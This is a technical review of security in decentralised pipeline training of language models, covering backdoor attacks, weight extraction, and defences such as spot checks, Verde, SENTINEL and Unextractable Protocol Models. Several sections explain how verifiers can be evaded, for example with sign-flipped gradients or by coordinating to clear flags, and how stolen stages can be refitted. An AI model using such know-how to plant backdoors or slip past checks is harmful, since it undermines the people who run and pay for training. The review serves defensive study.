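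A checker can look for tampering by repeating only a sample of the weight updates. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for owners who delegate training to outside providers. It assigns work at random, rechecks about 10 per cent of training steps and relies on continued training to absorb backdoors that the checks miss. If an attacker tampered with 20 steps and the owner chose the steps to recheck at random, the chance of catching at least one would be $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88 per cent. To recheck a pipeline stage, the owner would also need trusted records of its inputs.

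Defenders can also examine the model itself. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) compares how a model's internal representations change during fine-tuning with how they change during clean fine-tuning. The method reliably separated clean updates from eight kinds of backdoor on four datasets. It suits this threat because it measures the effect of the weights and doesn't need the trigger, but nobody seems to have tried it on a pipeline.

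### How far the result reaches

Ersoy and colleagues prepare their attack without using the victim's data, and they describe it as independent of the learned domain or dataset. However, they tested it on only one fine-tuning dataset, one small model and one position in the pipeline. The fine-tuning lasted 750 steps, compared with 60,000 in Agora's pretraining run, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a backdoor would survive months of further training.

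The attacker also has to know the base model. Ersoy and colleagues argue that this is realistic, because an owner could not give a proprietary model to strangers without exposing it. Their argument holds for fine-tuning a public model. In pretraining, as with activation inversion, the attacker has no public model to work from unless the organiser publishes checkpoints.

The need to know how the model is split is a smaller obstacle for an attacker. According to Avraham and colleagues, Agora's central Authorizer service sends each newcomer to a stage that needs more capacity, so contributors cannot choose their layers. Ersoy and colleagues point out that an attacker could still prepare a separate change for every possible stage, though this would take more computation beforehand.

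Nobody seems to have published a replication or a defence built for this attack since the paper appeared in April 2026. Ersoy and colleagues leave countermeasures to future work.

### Whether honest replicas would dilute the change

The experiment had one machine per stage, whereas SWARM and Agora have several. The effect of replicas probably depends on what they average.

SWARM's replicas average their weight gradients, and each then updates its own weights. If the attacker secretly changed its own copy of the weights, the change would stay in that copy. It would affect the microbatches that pass through that machine, but if the organiser took the final weights from an honest replica, the backdoor would be largely or entirely missing. To spread the backdoor, the attacker would have to include the change in the weight gradient it reports. That gradient would again be a false message, which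 robust aggregation can act on.

Agora's replicas average the weights themselves, so an altered copy directly affects the others. With 16 replicas and one attacker, each averaging would pass on a sixteenth of the change. A federated attacker faces the same dilution, and in both settings the attacker can overcome it by adding the change repeatedly. Honest training on text without the trigger may do little to remove what accumulates.

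*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen when each machine holds a full copy of the model. In its experiment, 16 machines fine-tuned a language model by exchanging adapters, small sets of trainable weights added to a fixed base model, and averaging them with their neighbours' adapters. One attacker kept sending an adapter that made the model refuse any request containing a trigger. The honest machines looked almost normal for twelve rounds, but by the end the worst affected refused up to 78 per cent of triggered requests, compared with about 5 per cent when there was no attacker. Because each machine averaged only with its neighbours, the attacker's adapter made up a larger share of its neighbours' averages than it would if all 16 replicas averaged together.

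In Biswas and colleagues' defence, every receiver prompts a neighbour's adapter and votes on whether its behaviour is suspicious. This reduced the attack's average success rate among the attacker's neighbours from 48–63 per cent to at most 2.2 per cent. A replica in a pipeline can't run this check, because a few middle layers can't answer a prompt on their own. The organiser could send test prompts through the whole pipeline, but these tests are designed to detect a model that refuses too readily, and Ersoy and colleagues' backdoor makes a model comply too readily.

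Replicas could instead take the median of their weights, which would ignore one copy that differed clearly from the rest. A gradual change is harder to exclude, because an attacker could try to keep each step within the normal drift between Agora's replicas.

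## What a participant can learn about the model's weights

A pipeline exposes less of the model to a participant than federated averaging does, but more of the training text. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* that a federated participant can download the latest weights and keep them without contributing anything.

A copy also helps an attacker design inputs that fool the model. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) warns that sending out the model may give any malicious participant full access to its weights, whereas attackers of a model in a datacenter more often see only its answers. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) gives the example of a spam filter that several participants train together. One of them can use its copy to write spam that passes the others' filters.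 Training the filter on such inputs protected it less against participants than against outsiders.

In a pipeline, a contributor's single stage is of little use without the others.

### What counts as extraction

A thief can succeed without an exact copy of the weights by obtaining a model that works about as well for much less than the cost of training a new one. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, calls a model unextractable if no participant or group can get a usable version without using more computing power than training from scratch would take. If participants could extract the model, someone could run a copy more cheaply elsewhere, and the contributors would lose income from the original.

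Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2025), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, turn this into a ratio,

$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{C(M')}{C(\hat M)},$$

where $C(\hat M)$ is the computing power needed to train the original model. $C(M')$ is what the attacker spends, including the work done while taking part, to get a model that performs within a chosen tolerance of the original. In federated averaging the ratio is close to zero. The team considers a ratio above 0.1 probably enough to stop individual attackers, which is a much weaker standard than Long's earlier one, under which the ratio has to exceed 1.

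An attacker with most of the layers may be able to train replacements for the rest. Li, Rakin and colleagues tested this on an 11-layer image classifier, with the last five layers on a server that returned gradients but no predictions. Their best attack produced a copy with over 90 per cent accuracy, less than two points below the original. Without any of the original training data, they still reached about 85 per cent. The attacks failed when the server kept many more layers. Pluralis kept 12 of Agora's 32 blocks on its own machines, but we can't tell from a small image classifier whether that would be enough to protect a language model.

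### Collecting the stages

Several people can each take a different stage and combine their copies of the weights. If an organiser assigns machines to five open stages at random, a group with five machines has a 4 per cent chance of covering all the stages at once. The chance rises to 52 per cent with ten machines and 94 per cent with 20. Ten machines would have been only about a sixth of Agora's contributor nodes at its busiest.

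One machine can also collect all five stages over time by leaving and rejoining under a new identity. With random assignment, it would need about 11 assignments on average to get all five. Its departures might not stand out, since Agora's contributors often left and rejoined. During training, the weights change between visits, so the collected stages don't match exactly. This protects the model mainly in early training, when the weights change fastest. If participants also serve the finished model to customers, the attacker can take as long as necessary, because the weights no longer change.

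### Making old and new stages incompatible

Long and colleagues designed Unextractable Protocol Models to stop this gradual collection. The method keeps changing the coordinates in which neighbouring stages exchange activations. Suppose one stage ends with a matrix $A$ and the next begins with a matrix $B$, so that together they turn an input $x$ into $BAx$. The two stages then do the following:

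1. The first stage generates a random invertible matrix $T$ and sends it to the next stage.
2. The first stage replaces $A$ with $TA$, and the next replaces $B$ with $BT^{-1}$.
3. Both stages delete $T$.

The activation between the stages is now $TAx$ instead of $Ax$, but the result is the same because $(BT^{-1})(TA) = BA$. The stages repeat this regularly, applying each new transform on top of the earlier ones.

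For example, take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad T_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input $(1, 2)$, the first stage sends $(2, 3)$ and the second turns it into $(5, 6)$. The transform $T_1$ rotates activations by 90 degrees, and the new matrices are

$$T_1A=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad BT_1^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\-2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

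The first stage now sends $(-3, 2)$, and the second still produces $(5, 6)$. An attacker who combines the old first stage with the new second stage gets $(1, -4)$.

Anyone who knows $T_1$ can correct the mismatch by applying $T_1$ to the old activation. Long and colleagues call this correction a bridge matrix. A machine that switched stages between two consecutive transforms would know the bridge matrix, so the protocol makes newcomers wait for two transforms before they receive a stage. By then the bridge matrix is a product such as $T_2T_1$, and the attacker lacks at least one of the factors.

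Transformers need extra matrices because each block adds its input to its result, and both must use the same coordinates. Long and colleagues therefore put a matrix on the direct path that carries the input to this addition, converting it from the incoming coordinates to the outgoing ones. They also adapt the layers that rescale activations to a standard size. The matrix on the direct path depends on the transforms at both ends of the stage, so an attacker can't collect matching pairs of neighbours at different times and join them later.

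### Accuracy and overhead

Rounding errors from repeated transforms could damage a model. Long and colleagues applied 10,000 transforms to Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, two small public models, without further training. With 32-bit numbers, perplexity changed by less than 0.01. With 16-bit numbers, the errors eventually made the models unusable unless the machine kept a more precise copy of the weights on disk and applied each transform to that copy.

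When Llama-3.2-1B was answering prompts, one transform every 30 seconds added about 3 per cent to the running time, 0.1 per cent to network traffic and 10 per cent to memory use. In training, a transform every 100 steps added 1.6 per cent to the time and less than 1 per cent to memory use. These figures come from simulations on single machines, so they may differ on a real network.

The training tests used three sizes of GPT-2 and 1.9 billion tokens. Orthogonal transforms, which rotate or reflect activations without changing their lengths, changed the final loss by at most 0.01. Transforms that also stretched or shrank some directions by up to about 10 per cent raised it from 3.16–3.28 to 3.66–4.48.

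These tests used an optimizer called Muon because Adam stores averages of squared gradients, which can't be converted to new coordinates. Squaring removes the signs needed for the conversion. For example, the gradients $(3, 4)$ and $(3, -4)$ both have the squares 9 and 16, but after a 45-degree rotation, the squares are 0.5 and 24.5 for the first gradient and 24.5 and 0.5 for the second.

### What colluding machines can still do

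Transforms offer no protection against a group that holds every stage at the same moment, because those stages fit together. Long and colleagues rely on this being unlikely. They assume that most participants are honest, that the attacker controls only a small share $p$ of the machines, and that the protocol randomly assigns machines to $S$ stages with $R$ replicas each. The attacker needs every stage within three consecutive transform steps. If the protocol redraws all the assignments at every step, the chance of success within $T$ steps is about

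$$1-\left(1-q^S\right)^{T-2}, \qquad q = 1-(1-p)^{3R},$$

where $q$ is the chance of getting a particular stage at least once in three steps.

With ten stages and ten replicas of each, an attacker who controls one machine in a thousand would almost certainly collect every stage within 1,000 steps if the system used no transforms. Transforms reduce that chance to less than one in a trillion. However, an attacker who controls one machine in a hundred would still have about a 76 per cent chance over a million steps. At one transform every 30 seconds, that many steps would take less than a year.

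Long and colleagues recommend leaving machines at their assigned stages, which gives attackers far fewer draws than the formula assumes. But a machine that stays in place also takes part in every transform at both of its boundaries, and it can keep them. In a three-stage pipeline, an attacker could keep one machine in the middle stage while another visited the first stage and later the last. The middle machine's records would supply both bridge matrices. In a longer pipeline, attackers who stayed at every second stage could collect the other stages one at a time. This follows from how the method works, but the team's probabilities do not include it.

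### Refitting mismatched stages

An attacker without those records can try to calculate the bridge. If the same text crosses a boundary at both times, its activation changes from $h$ to $\hat T h$, where $\hat T$ is the bridge matrix. In the two-dimensional example, two pairs of $h$ and $\hat T h$ are enough to find $\hat T$ if neither $h$ is a multiple of the other. Llama-3.2-1B has a width of 2,048, so the attacker would need 2,048 pairs with linearly independent $h$ vectors. One long passage might supply them, because each token has its own activation.

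Long and colleagues consider this impractical because the attacker is very unlikely to receive the same text both times. Training also changes the weights in between. Their argument is reasonable for training on a large dataset, but weaker for a finished model that serves customers. An attacker could also be a customer and send the same long prompt on different days, a case the paper does not discuss.

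The attacker may not need repeated text. Orthogonal transforms preserve the distances between activations, so an attacker could collect many activations from before and after a transform and try to align the two sets by their shape. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) describes a way to do this for two separately trained networks. With 1,024 samples and no matched pairs, it joined parts of the networks about as accurately as a standard method that used matched pairs. Nobody seems to have tried this against Unextractable Protocol Models.

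Long and colleagues tested whether further training could repair a stolen model. They treated each layer of Llama-3.2-1B as a stage and combined layers from different times. The combined model started with a perplexity above 60,000, about the same as random weights. Lowering the perplexity to 20, close to the original's 19, took at least 60 per cent of the computing power needed to train a new model to that level. Reaching 17 took about 80 per cent. Both figures are far above the team's threshold of 10 per cent, but the model still fails Long's stricter definition because stealing it takes less computing power than training a new one.

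Repair may require less computation in practice. The blocks within a stolen stage still fit together, so a thief who took four-block stages like Agora's would have fewer mismatched boundaries to repair. Long and colleagues mention trying fewer mismatches but do not report how much training those needed. A thief could also keep the stolen layers fixed and train only the bridge matrices, which for this model would mean adjusting about four million numbers per boundary instead of more than a billion in total. Long and colleagues do not report testing this.

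### Secrecy makes checking harder

Changing the coordinates interferes with defences that compare new messages with earlier ones. The verifier of Dolatabadi and colleagues keeps a running average of each number in the activation and compares each number in a new message with its average. If the averages were $(2, 3)$ before the transform in the example, honest messages would average $(-3, 2)$ after it, and the verifier might flag honest workers. A random rotation of an activation with thousands of numbers would change the sign of about half the averages.

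A verifier that knew $T$ could apply it to the stored average and continue. But an attacker with a complete record of the transforms could join stages from any two dates, so the verifier would have to keep the record secret. The verifier could instead measure only properties that rotations preserve, such as an activation's length, but it would miss a worker who flipped every sign. This conflict is an inference from the two designs, which nobody seems to have tested together. The conflict also affects Long and colleagues' proposal to detect forged activations partly by comparing them with activations from earlier steps.

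Keeping the full weights secret also prevents honest participants from checking them for a backdoor. Long and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method and suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour instead.

### When the base model is public

Hiding the weights protects less in fine-tuning, because developers usually start from a public model. A thief who downloads that model lacks only the changes made by fine-tuning. The public copy, which already helps attackers reconstruct text and prepare backdoors, may also help them undo the transforms. In the example, an attacker who knew $A$ and received $T_1A$ could calculate $T_1 = (T_1A)A^{-1}$. Fine-tuning would make this inexact, but the attacker could look for the rotation that best fits all the stage's weights.

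*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in models that run on customers' own devices. The protection methods it studied disguise fine-tuned weights by reordering, rescaling and masking them. The attack compared the disguised weights with the public base model, then used a small set of labelled examples to repair the remaining differences. The resulting copies performed about as well as the originals. The attack relies on the disguises leaving the directions of the weight matrices' columns largely intact. A random rotation can change those directions, so an attacker would need to adapt the method before it could work against Unextractable Protocol Models.

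## How a stage's work can be checked

A defender can check a message between two stages by repeating the computation that should have produced it and comparing the results. This reveals any error but takes about as much computing power as the original work. The defender can instead compare the message with what the stage normally sends. This takes very little computing power but can miss a false message that looks normal.

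### Repeating the previous stage's work

Lu and colleagues designed a pipeline in which each stage checks the one before it. Stage $i$ holds its own layers and a copy of the layers of stage $i-1$. On the forward pass, the check works as follows:

1. Stage $i-1$ sends its output and also the input that it says it used.
2. Stage $i$ runs its copy of the layers on that input and checks that the result equals the output it received.
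3. Stage $i-2$ sends its own output directly to stage $i$, which checks that it matches the input in step 1.
4. If either comparison fails, stage $i$ raises an alarm. Otherwise it runs its own layers.

Step 3 stops an attacker from inventing an input. In the three-weight model used earlier, the second machine should multiply 2 by 3 and send 6. If it sends −6 and reports an input of 2, the third machine computes 6 and detects the mismatch. If the second machine instead reports an input of −2, the multiplication checks out, because −2 times 3 is −6, but the first machine's direct message shows that the input was 2.

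Lu and colleagues say this method detects every false message. They support this with a logical argument and did not test detection separately from the rest of their system. They assume that the attacker controls only one stage. If an attacker controls both stages 3 and 4, stage 3 can send the same false output to stages 4 and 5. Stage 4 raises no alarm and computes correctly on the false input, so both of stage 5's comparisons pass.

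The paper describes only the forward pass in detail and treats the backward pass as its mirror image. To check a returned activation gradient the same way, a stage would also need a copy of the layers after its own. Each contributor would then hold three stages of the model instead of one, which would make the weights much easier to steal.

Dolatabadi and colleagues calculated that full duplication would halve the speed, assuming that half the workers repeat the other half's work. They call this a conceptual comparison.

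A checker could skip the weight gradients, which take about a third of the work in a training step and are not sent to neighbouring stages. Recomputing only the messages a stage sends would lower training speed to about 60 per cent of the speed without checking. But the checker would then have to copy its updated weights from the worker it is checking, along with any backdoor in them.

### Why an alarm does not identify the culprit

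If stage 4 raises an alarm, stage 3 may have sent a false output, or stage 4 may be lying. Stage 2 may also have sent the correct activation to stage 3 and a different one to stage 4, to make stage 3's output appear false.

Lu and colleagues route all messages through a trusted central server, so that stages 3 and 4 receive the same copy of stage 2's output. This rules out stage 2 as the dishonest one, but the server can't determine whether stage 3 or stage 4 is dishonest, so it skips both and sends stage 2's output straight to stage 5. Stage 5 can still use this output because the skipped blocks would only have added to it.

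Stage 2 also has to leave its weights unchanged for that step, because stage 3 holds the copy of stage 2's layers and can't update that copy while the server is bypassing stage 3. In a six-stage model, half the stages therefore learn nothing from a batch that triggers an alarm. Even so, training loss was lower at most points than when the team restarted the batch after each alarm, though the comparison left out the steps under attack.

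A dishonest stage 4 could use this rule to sabotage training by raising an alarm at every step, which would remove an honest stage 3 as well as itself. Random routing might expose it. If each stage had eight replicas, the dishonest machine would appear in all its own alarms, while each honest neighbour would appear in only about one in eight of them.

### Random spot checks

Checking a random sample of a stage's work takes less computing power than checking all of it. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* describes a pipeline in which machines called validators do this. When the replicas of a stage synchronise, a validator copies the weights and optimizer state of a randomly chosen worker, then repeats that worker's forward and backward passes until the next synchronisation. Workers don't know when a validator is checking them, so they can't behave well only at those times.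 In the first release, their pay depends on how many backward passes they complete successfully in the periods that validators check.

The validator copies the worker's weights and updates its copy during the check, so it should detect any alteration the worker makes to its own weights in that period. It would miss an earlier alteration, because the copied weights would already include it.

The validator compares messages by cosine similarity instead of requiring exact equality, which allows for rounding differences and the occasional skipped message. An attacker can exploit this tolerance, because a message with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the correct one can contain an error about a seventh as long as the correct message. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so an activation gradient multiplied by 100 would still score a perfect 1. Oversized activation gradients caused some of the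 worst damage in the sabotage experiments, so a validator should compare lengths too.

Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random checks because some attacks ruin training within a few steps. That objection is strongest when workers send few messages. In their main experiment, each worker sent two messages per step, an activation and an activation gradient, so a checker that recomputed 1 per cent of messages would need 50 steps on average to catch a worker that falsified every message.

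In Agora, a middle-stage replica processed about 128 sequences per step, which makes 256 messages if each sequence travels separately. If a worker falsified all of them, the same 1 per cent check would have a 92 per cent chance of catching it within one step, provided the checker could keep up. The chance would be only 18 per cent if the worker falsified 20 messages in the whole run.

### Verde's referee

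When two workers run the same computation and get different results, someone has to decide which is right. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses a referee that needs far less computing power than the workers. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and recomputes only that operation.

To make this possible, each worker records hashes of its training state. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes completely if even one bit of the data changes. Suppose two workers each train for 8,000 steps and record a hash every 400 steps:

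1. The referee compares the two lists and finds the first interval in which they diverge, such as steps 2,000 to 2,400.
2. Both workers repeat those 400 steps and record a hash every 20 steps, which narrows the dispute to 20 steps.
3. They repeat those 20 steps with a hash after each one, which narrows it to a single step.
4. For that step, each worker supplies hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation where they differ.
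5. If the workers agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee recomputes the operation and rejects the wrong answer.

The workers repeat 420 of the 8,000 steps, or about 5 per cent. Recomputing one operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. If the workers disagree about an operation's inputs, the referee can usually settle it using hashes that both have already accepted.

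A majority vote needs most of the workers to be honest, but Verde needs only one honest worker. If all the workers are dishonest, Verde's referee accepts a wrong result.

Verde hashes the weights as well as the calculations, so it should also detect the gradual backdoor of Ersoy and colleagues the first time the attacker changes the weights.

Arun and colleagues designed Verde for workers who each run the whole job on one graphics card, and they leave pipelines to future work. An organiser using it on a single stage would have to send two replicas the same microbatches, and would need hashes of the messages they received so that neither could blame a false input. Later stages might still train on a false message before the referee settled the dispute. Verde is therefore better suited to punishing a cheat or rejecting a finished result than to protecting a live run.

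### Why the results must match bit for bit

Verde works only if honest workers get exactly the same numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, $(100 + 0.4) + 0.4$ gives 100 because both sums round down, but $100 + (0.4 + 0.4)$ gives 101 because 100.8 rounds up.

Graphics cards split long sums among many small processors, and different cards split them differently. Two honest workers with different cards could therefore get different results, and so different hashes, from the first step. This would cause a dispute where nobody had cheated, and the referee's hardware might give a third result. The design by Lu and colleagues has the same problem, because it tests whether two activations are equal. Their experiments used four kinds of graphics card.

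Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a software library that performs the additions in the same order on every card. The fixed order slows training because each card can do less work in parallel. The table shows how much extra time RepOps needed.

| Task | Graphics card | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| The same | T4, 16 GB | 374% |
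| Fine-tuning a Llama model with 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 126% |
| Multiplying large matrices | RTX 3090, 24 GB | 60–70% |

The RTX 3090 was the only consumer card in these tests. The paper's introduction puts the slowdown for large matrix multiplications at less than 30 per cent, but the measured slowdown on this card was higher. RepOps also supports only 32-bit numbers. Developers often train with 16-bit numbers to save time and memory, so the slowdown compared with normal practice would be larger.

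Exact repetition adds much less overhead when all the cards are the same, because the software only has to make one type of card repeat its own results. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports an overhead of 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a Llama model with seven billion parameters on eight identical H100 cards. An organiser who owns the hardware can use identical cards, but this isn't possible in an open run that accepts many kinds of consumer card.

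### Comparing messages with what is normal

SENTINEL, the defence by Dolatabadi and colleagues, avoids repeating the work. A trusted verifier node between two stages keeps a running average of the activations that pass through it:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, \bar h_t .$$

Here $\bar h_t$ is the average of the replicas' activations at step $t$, and $m_t$ contains a running average of each number in the activation. In the main experiments $\beta$ is 0.9, so each new step contributes a tenth of the average. Activation gradients have a separate running average with $\beta = 0.8$. Only honest workers take part in the first 1,000 steps, so the verifiers can establish what is normal.

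An honest activation doesn't equal the running average, because it represents a particular text. The verifier therefore checks whether a message is an unusual distance from the average. It measures the distance in four ways:

- The mean absolute difference is the average gap between corresponding numbers.
- The normalised Euclidean distance first gives both arrays the same mean and spread, then averages the squared gaps. It picks up changes in the pattern of the numbers, whatever their size.
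- The sign flip ratio is the share of numbers whose sign differs from that of their running average.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both arrays onto random directions and compares how the resulting values are distributed.

Suppose the running average is $(2, -1, 3, 1)$ and an honest worker sends $(1.5, -0.5, 2.5, 1.2)$. The mean absolute difference is 0.425, and the sign flip ratio is 0 because no signs differ. If the worker reverses every sign, the difference rises to 3.175 and the sign flip ratio rises to 1. If it instead multiplies the honest message by ten, the difference rises to 12.5 but the sign flip ratio stays at 0.

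The verifier sets its thresholds from the distances of recent honest messages. It sorts them and finds the quartiles $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, below which a quarter, half and three quarters of the distances fall. It flags a message with distance $\Gamma$ if

$$|\Gamma - q_2| \ge k\,(q_3 - q_1).$$

If the quartiles are 0.40, 0.42 and 0.46 and $k$ is 1.5, the verifier flags any distance of at most 0.33 or at least 0.51. It therefore flags messages that are suspiciously close to the average as well as those too far from it. The verifier adjusts $k$ during training to keep the false alarm rate near a chosen target.

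The verifier bans a worker after five violations and subtracts one from the count after 100 clean steps in a row. It bans a worker immediately if even one message exceeds the threshold a hundredfold.

### Keeping the blame off honest workers

A false activation makes the outputs of later stages look unusual too, so a simple detector would flag honest workers. When a SENTINEL verifier flags an activation, it notifies later verifiers that the microbatch is tainted. They then don't count the unusual outputs against their own workers or include those outputs in the running averages.

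The microbatch still continues to the end of the pipeline. During the backward pass, the verifiers replace its activation gradients with the running average, so the workers don't train on gradients distorted by the false message. If an attacker falsifies an activation gradient instead, the verifiers make the same replacement for the earlier stages. The SWARM version replaced these gradients with zeros, which made training more stable.

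This assigns blame better than the design by Lu and colleagues. The verifier that first detects an unusual message can identify which worker sent it, and a dishonest worker can't raise an alarm against a neighbour. A verifier can still make a mistake, especially if an earlier verifier missed the original attack.

### What SENTINEL caught

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested SENTINEL against a mixture of attacks on the 0.6-billion-parameter model from their sabotage experiments. Three of the eight workers in each open stage were malicious, and each used a randomly chosen method to attack either activations or activation gradients.

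The team reports precision ($P$), the share of flagged workers that were malicious, and recall ($R$), the share of malicious workers that SENTINEL flagged. The combined score is $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. The worker counts in the table are calculated from these percentages.

| Training text | Attackers caught, out of 39 | Honest workers flagged, out of 65 | F1 | Final loss | Loss without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
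| C4 | 36 | 7 | 88% | 3.831 | 3.821 |
| FineWeb | 36 | 8 | 87% | 3.827 | 3.840 |
| OpenWebText | 34 | 3 | 90% | 3.784 | 3.778 |

The final loss was almost the same as without an attack. SENTINEL also caught every worker who sent zeros, ones or random numbers in the main tests of single attacks. It usually took six or seven steps to catch workers who sent false activations. It banned workers after a single step when they sent activation gradients made of ones or random numbers, which are far larger than normal gradients.

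The running average was essential, since comparing messages only with the current step's average mostly flagged honest workers.

SENTINEL also worked in longer and larger runs, though less reliably. Over 30,000 steps, its F1 was between 81 and 89 per cent. Half the workers in each stage were malicious in that test, but only one attacked at a time. In a four-billion-parameter model, SENTINEL caught 69 per cent of the attackers, and the final loss was 3.714 instead of 3.668. On SWARM, it caught two thirds of the attackers in the mixed test and accused no honest workers.

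Verifiers are cheap to rent because they don't need graphics cards. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that a verifier costs about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker in a training run for a four-billion-parameter model.

SENTINEL doesn't check the weight gradients that the replicas of a stage average. F1 was 87 per cent with Krum added at the averaging step and 83 per cent with Bulyan. With either method, the final loss was about 0.05 higher than with ordinary averaging.

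### What SENTINEL missed

Some attacks escaped detection completely. The first four rows of the table come from the 0.6-billion-parameter model and the last two from a 1.2-billion-parameter model. All six tests used the C4 dataset.

| What the attackers sent | Attackers caught | Final loss with SENTINEL | Loss without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation gradients with every sign flipped | None | 3.893 | 3.819 |
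| Activation gradients with 1% of signs flipped | None | 3.990 | 3.819 |
| Activation gradients with 10% of signs flipped | None | 3.982 | 3.819 |
| Activation gradients with 30% of signs flipped | None | 3.944 | 3.819 |
| Activations with added noise | None | 3.738 | 3.723 |
| Activation gradients with added noise | None | 3.805 | 3.723 |

SENTINEL caught every worker that flipped all the signs of an activation, but none that flipped all the signs of an activation gradient. This is probably because each number in an activation gradient is positive about as often as it is negative, so its running average is close to zero. If the average is $(0, 0)$, the message $(0.3, -0.2)$ and its flipped version $(-0.3, 0.2)$ are equally far from it. Activations have more stable averages away from zero, so a flip is easier to detect.

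SENTINEL may have missed the noise on the larger model because its settings were not tuned enough. The team chose each model's settings through preliminary experiments and did less of this for the larger one. A real organiser would also have to choose settings without knowing which attacks to expect. On the larger model, SENTINEL caught every worker who sent activations from 100 steps earlier, but more than 60 per cent of the workers it flagged were honest.

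Attackers who act together are harder to handle. Most of the single-attack tests had only a quarter of the attackers active at once, but in a separate test, false alarms rose sharply when more than 60 per cent coordinated. Dolatabadi and colleagues also warn that one undetected attacker on SWARM can distort many trainers' running averages, because microbatches take random routes. The trainers might then flag every honest worker in that stage.

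Another rule could help a coordinated group of attackers. If a verifier flags more than half of a stage's workers at one step, it clears the flags, on the assumption that training itself has changed. In a stage of eight workers, three attackers could have their flags cleared if two honest workers were also flagged at that step.

### Whether undetected attacks do little harm

Dolatabadi and colleagues reply that the attacks SENTINEL misses have little effect on training. They compared F1 with the final loss in more than 75 attack set-ups and found that SENTINEL caught strong attacks more often than weak ones. No undetected attack did nearly as much damage as zeros or stale activations did in unprotected runs.

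But flipping 1 per cent of the signs in activation gradients raised the loss by 0.17, a 19 per cent increase in perplexity. Random variation is unlikely to explain this, because the loss varied by less than 0.01 when the team repeated two other tests with five random seeds. Without an attack, doubling the model from 0.6 to 1.2 billion parameters lowered the loss by only 0.10, although the batch sizes differed slightly. An attack this damaging would more than cancel the benefit of doubling the model, which is a serious problem for the people paying for the run.

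The reply also depends on the right detector. Against mixed attacks, a detector using only the normalised Euclidean distance caught three quarters of the attackers, but the final loss was 10.27. One using only the mean absolute difference caught 89 per cent, and the loss was 3.88. Missing a few attackers can therefore ruin training, and even the full set of measures may miss attackers who use a method that nobody has tried.

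Dolatabadi and colleagues support their reply with a theorem, but its proof has a gap. They show that if a worker changes its message by at most $\varepsilon$, the measured distance changes by at most

$$L_\Omega (1 + \gamma_s)\, \varepsilon ,$$

where $L_\Omega$ is the greatest sensitivity of the measure and $\gamma_s$ is the share of malicious workers in the stage. A small enough change therefore stays below the threshold $\tau$. From this they conclude that an undetected change can't be larger than $\tau / (L_\Omega (1 + \gamma_s))$.

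A limit on how much the measure can respond to a change doesn't guarantee that it responds at all. Flipping the signs of an activation gradient moves it by twice its own length, yet its measured distance from the average hardly changes if that average is near zero. The theorem would need the measure to respond by at least some minimum amount to every harmful change, and the sign-flip results suggest that SENTINEL's measures don't.

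Loss is also the wrong test for backdoors, which can leave it almost unchanged, so neither the theorem nor the experiments establish a limit on this kind of harm. SENTINEL's running average might adapt to weights that change as gradually as those in the attack by Ersoy and colleagues. Nobody seems to have tested SENTINEL against that attack.

### Cryptographic proofs

A worker could attach a mathematical proof that it had computed its message correctly. The next stage could check the proof quickly without repeating the work or needing a second worker or a referee. A zero-knowledge proof would also hide the weights used in the computation.

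Producing the proof is far too slow for training. Arun and colleagues say it takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself, and they cite about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a model with 125 million parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a newer system that needs about 250 seconds on an A100 to prove one fine-tuning step that updates only a small set of weights added to a 13-billion-parameter model. They also quote an estimate that full training with proofs would take about 500,000 times as much work. At that rate, a stage that processed a microbatch in one second would need nearly six days to prove the result.

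Existing systems also convert the model's numbers to fixed-point format, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the graphics card performed.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a scheme with less overhead. The trainer would publish hashes of intermediate results during the run, and an auditor would later demand proofs of randomly chosen parts. They measured the slowdown from making calculations repeatable, but only estimated the trainer's total overhead, at about 2 to 10 per cent, not counting the work of producing the proofs. They expect a working prototype to take about 36 months.

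The scheme also relies on devices that record traffic between machines in a datacenter, and it doesn't yet cover training across several sites. It would need substantial changes to work with strangers' home computers. For now, an organiser with a trusted machine can check a random sample of a stage's work by recomputing it, which takes far fewer resources.

### Trusted hardware for correctness

Trusted hardware can keep a stage's work correct as well as secret. The machine's owner can't alter the messages or weights without breaking into the protected area, so nobody has to repeat the computation to check it.

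*SENTRA* (Zarezadeh, Eisoldt and colleagues, 2026) says that existing protected environments don't scale well and are still vulnerable to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from indirect signs such as timing or memory use. These attacks threaten the privacy of the text more directly than the correctness of the training.

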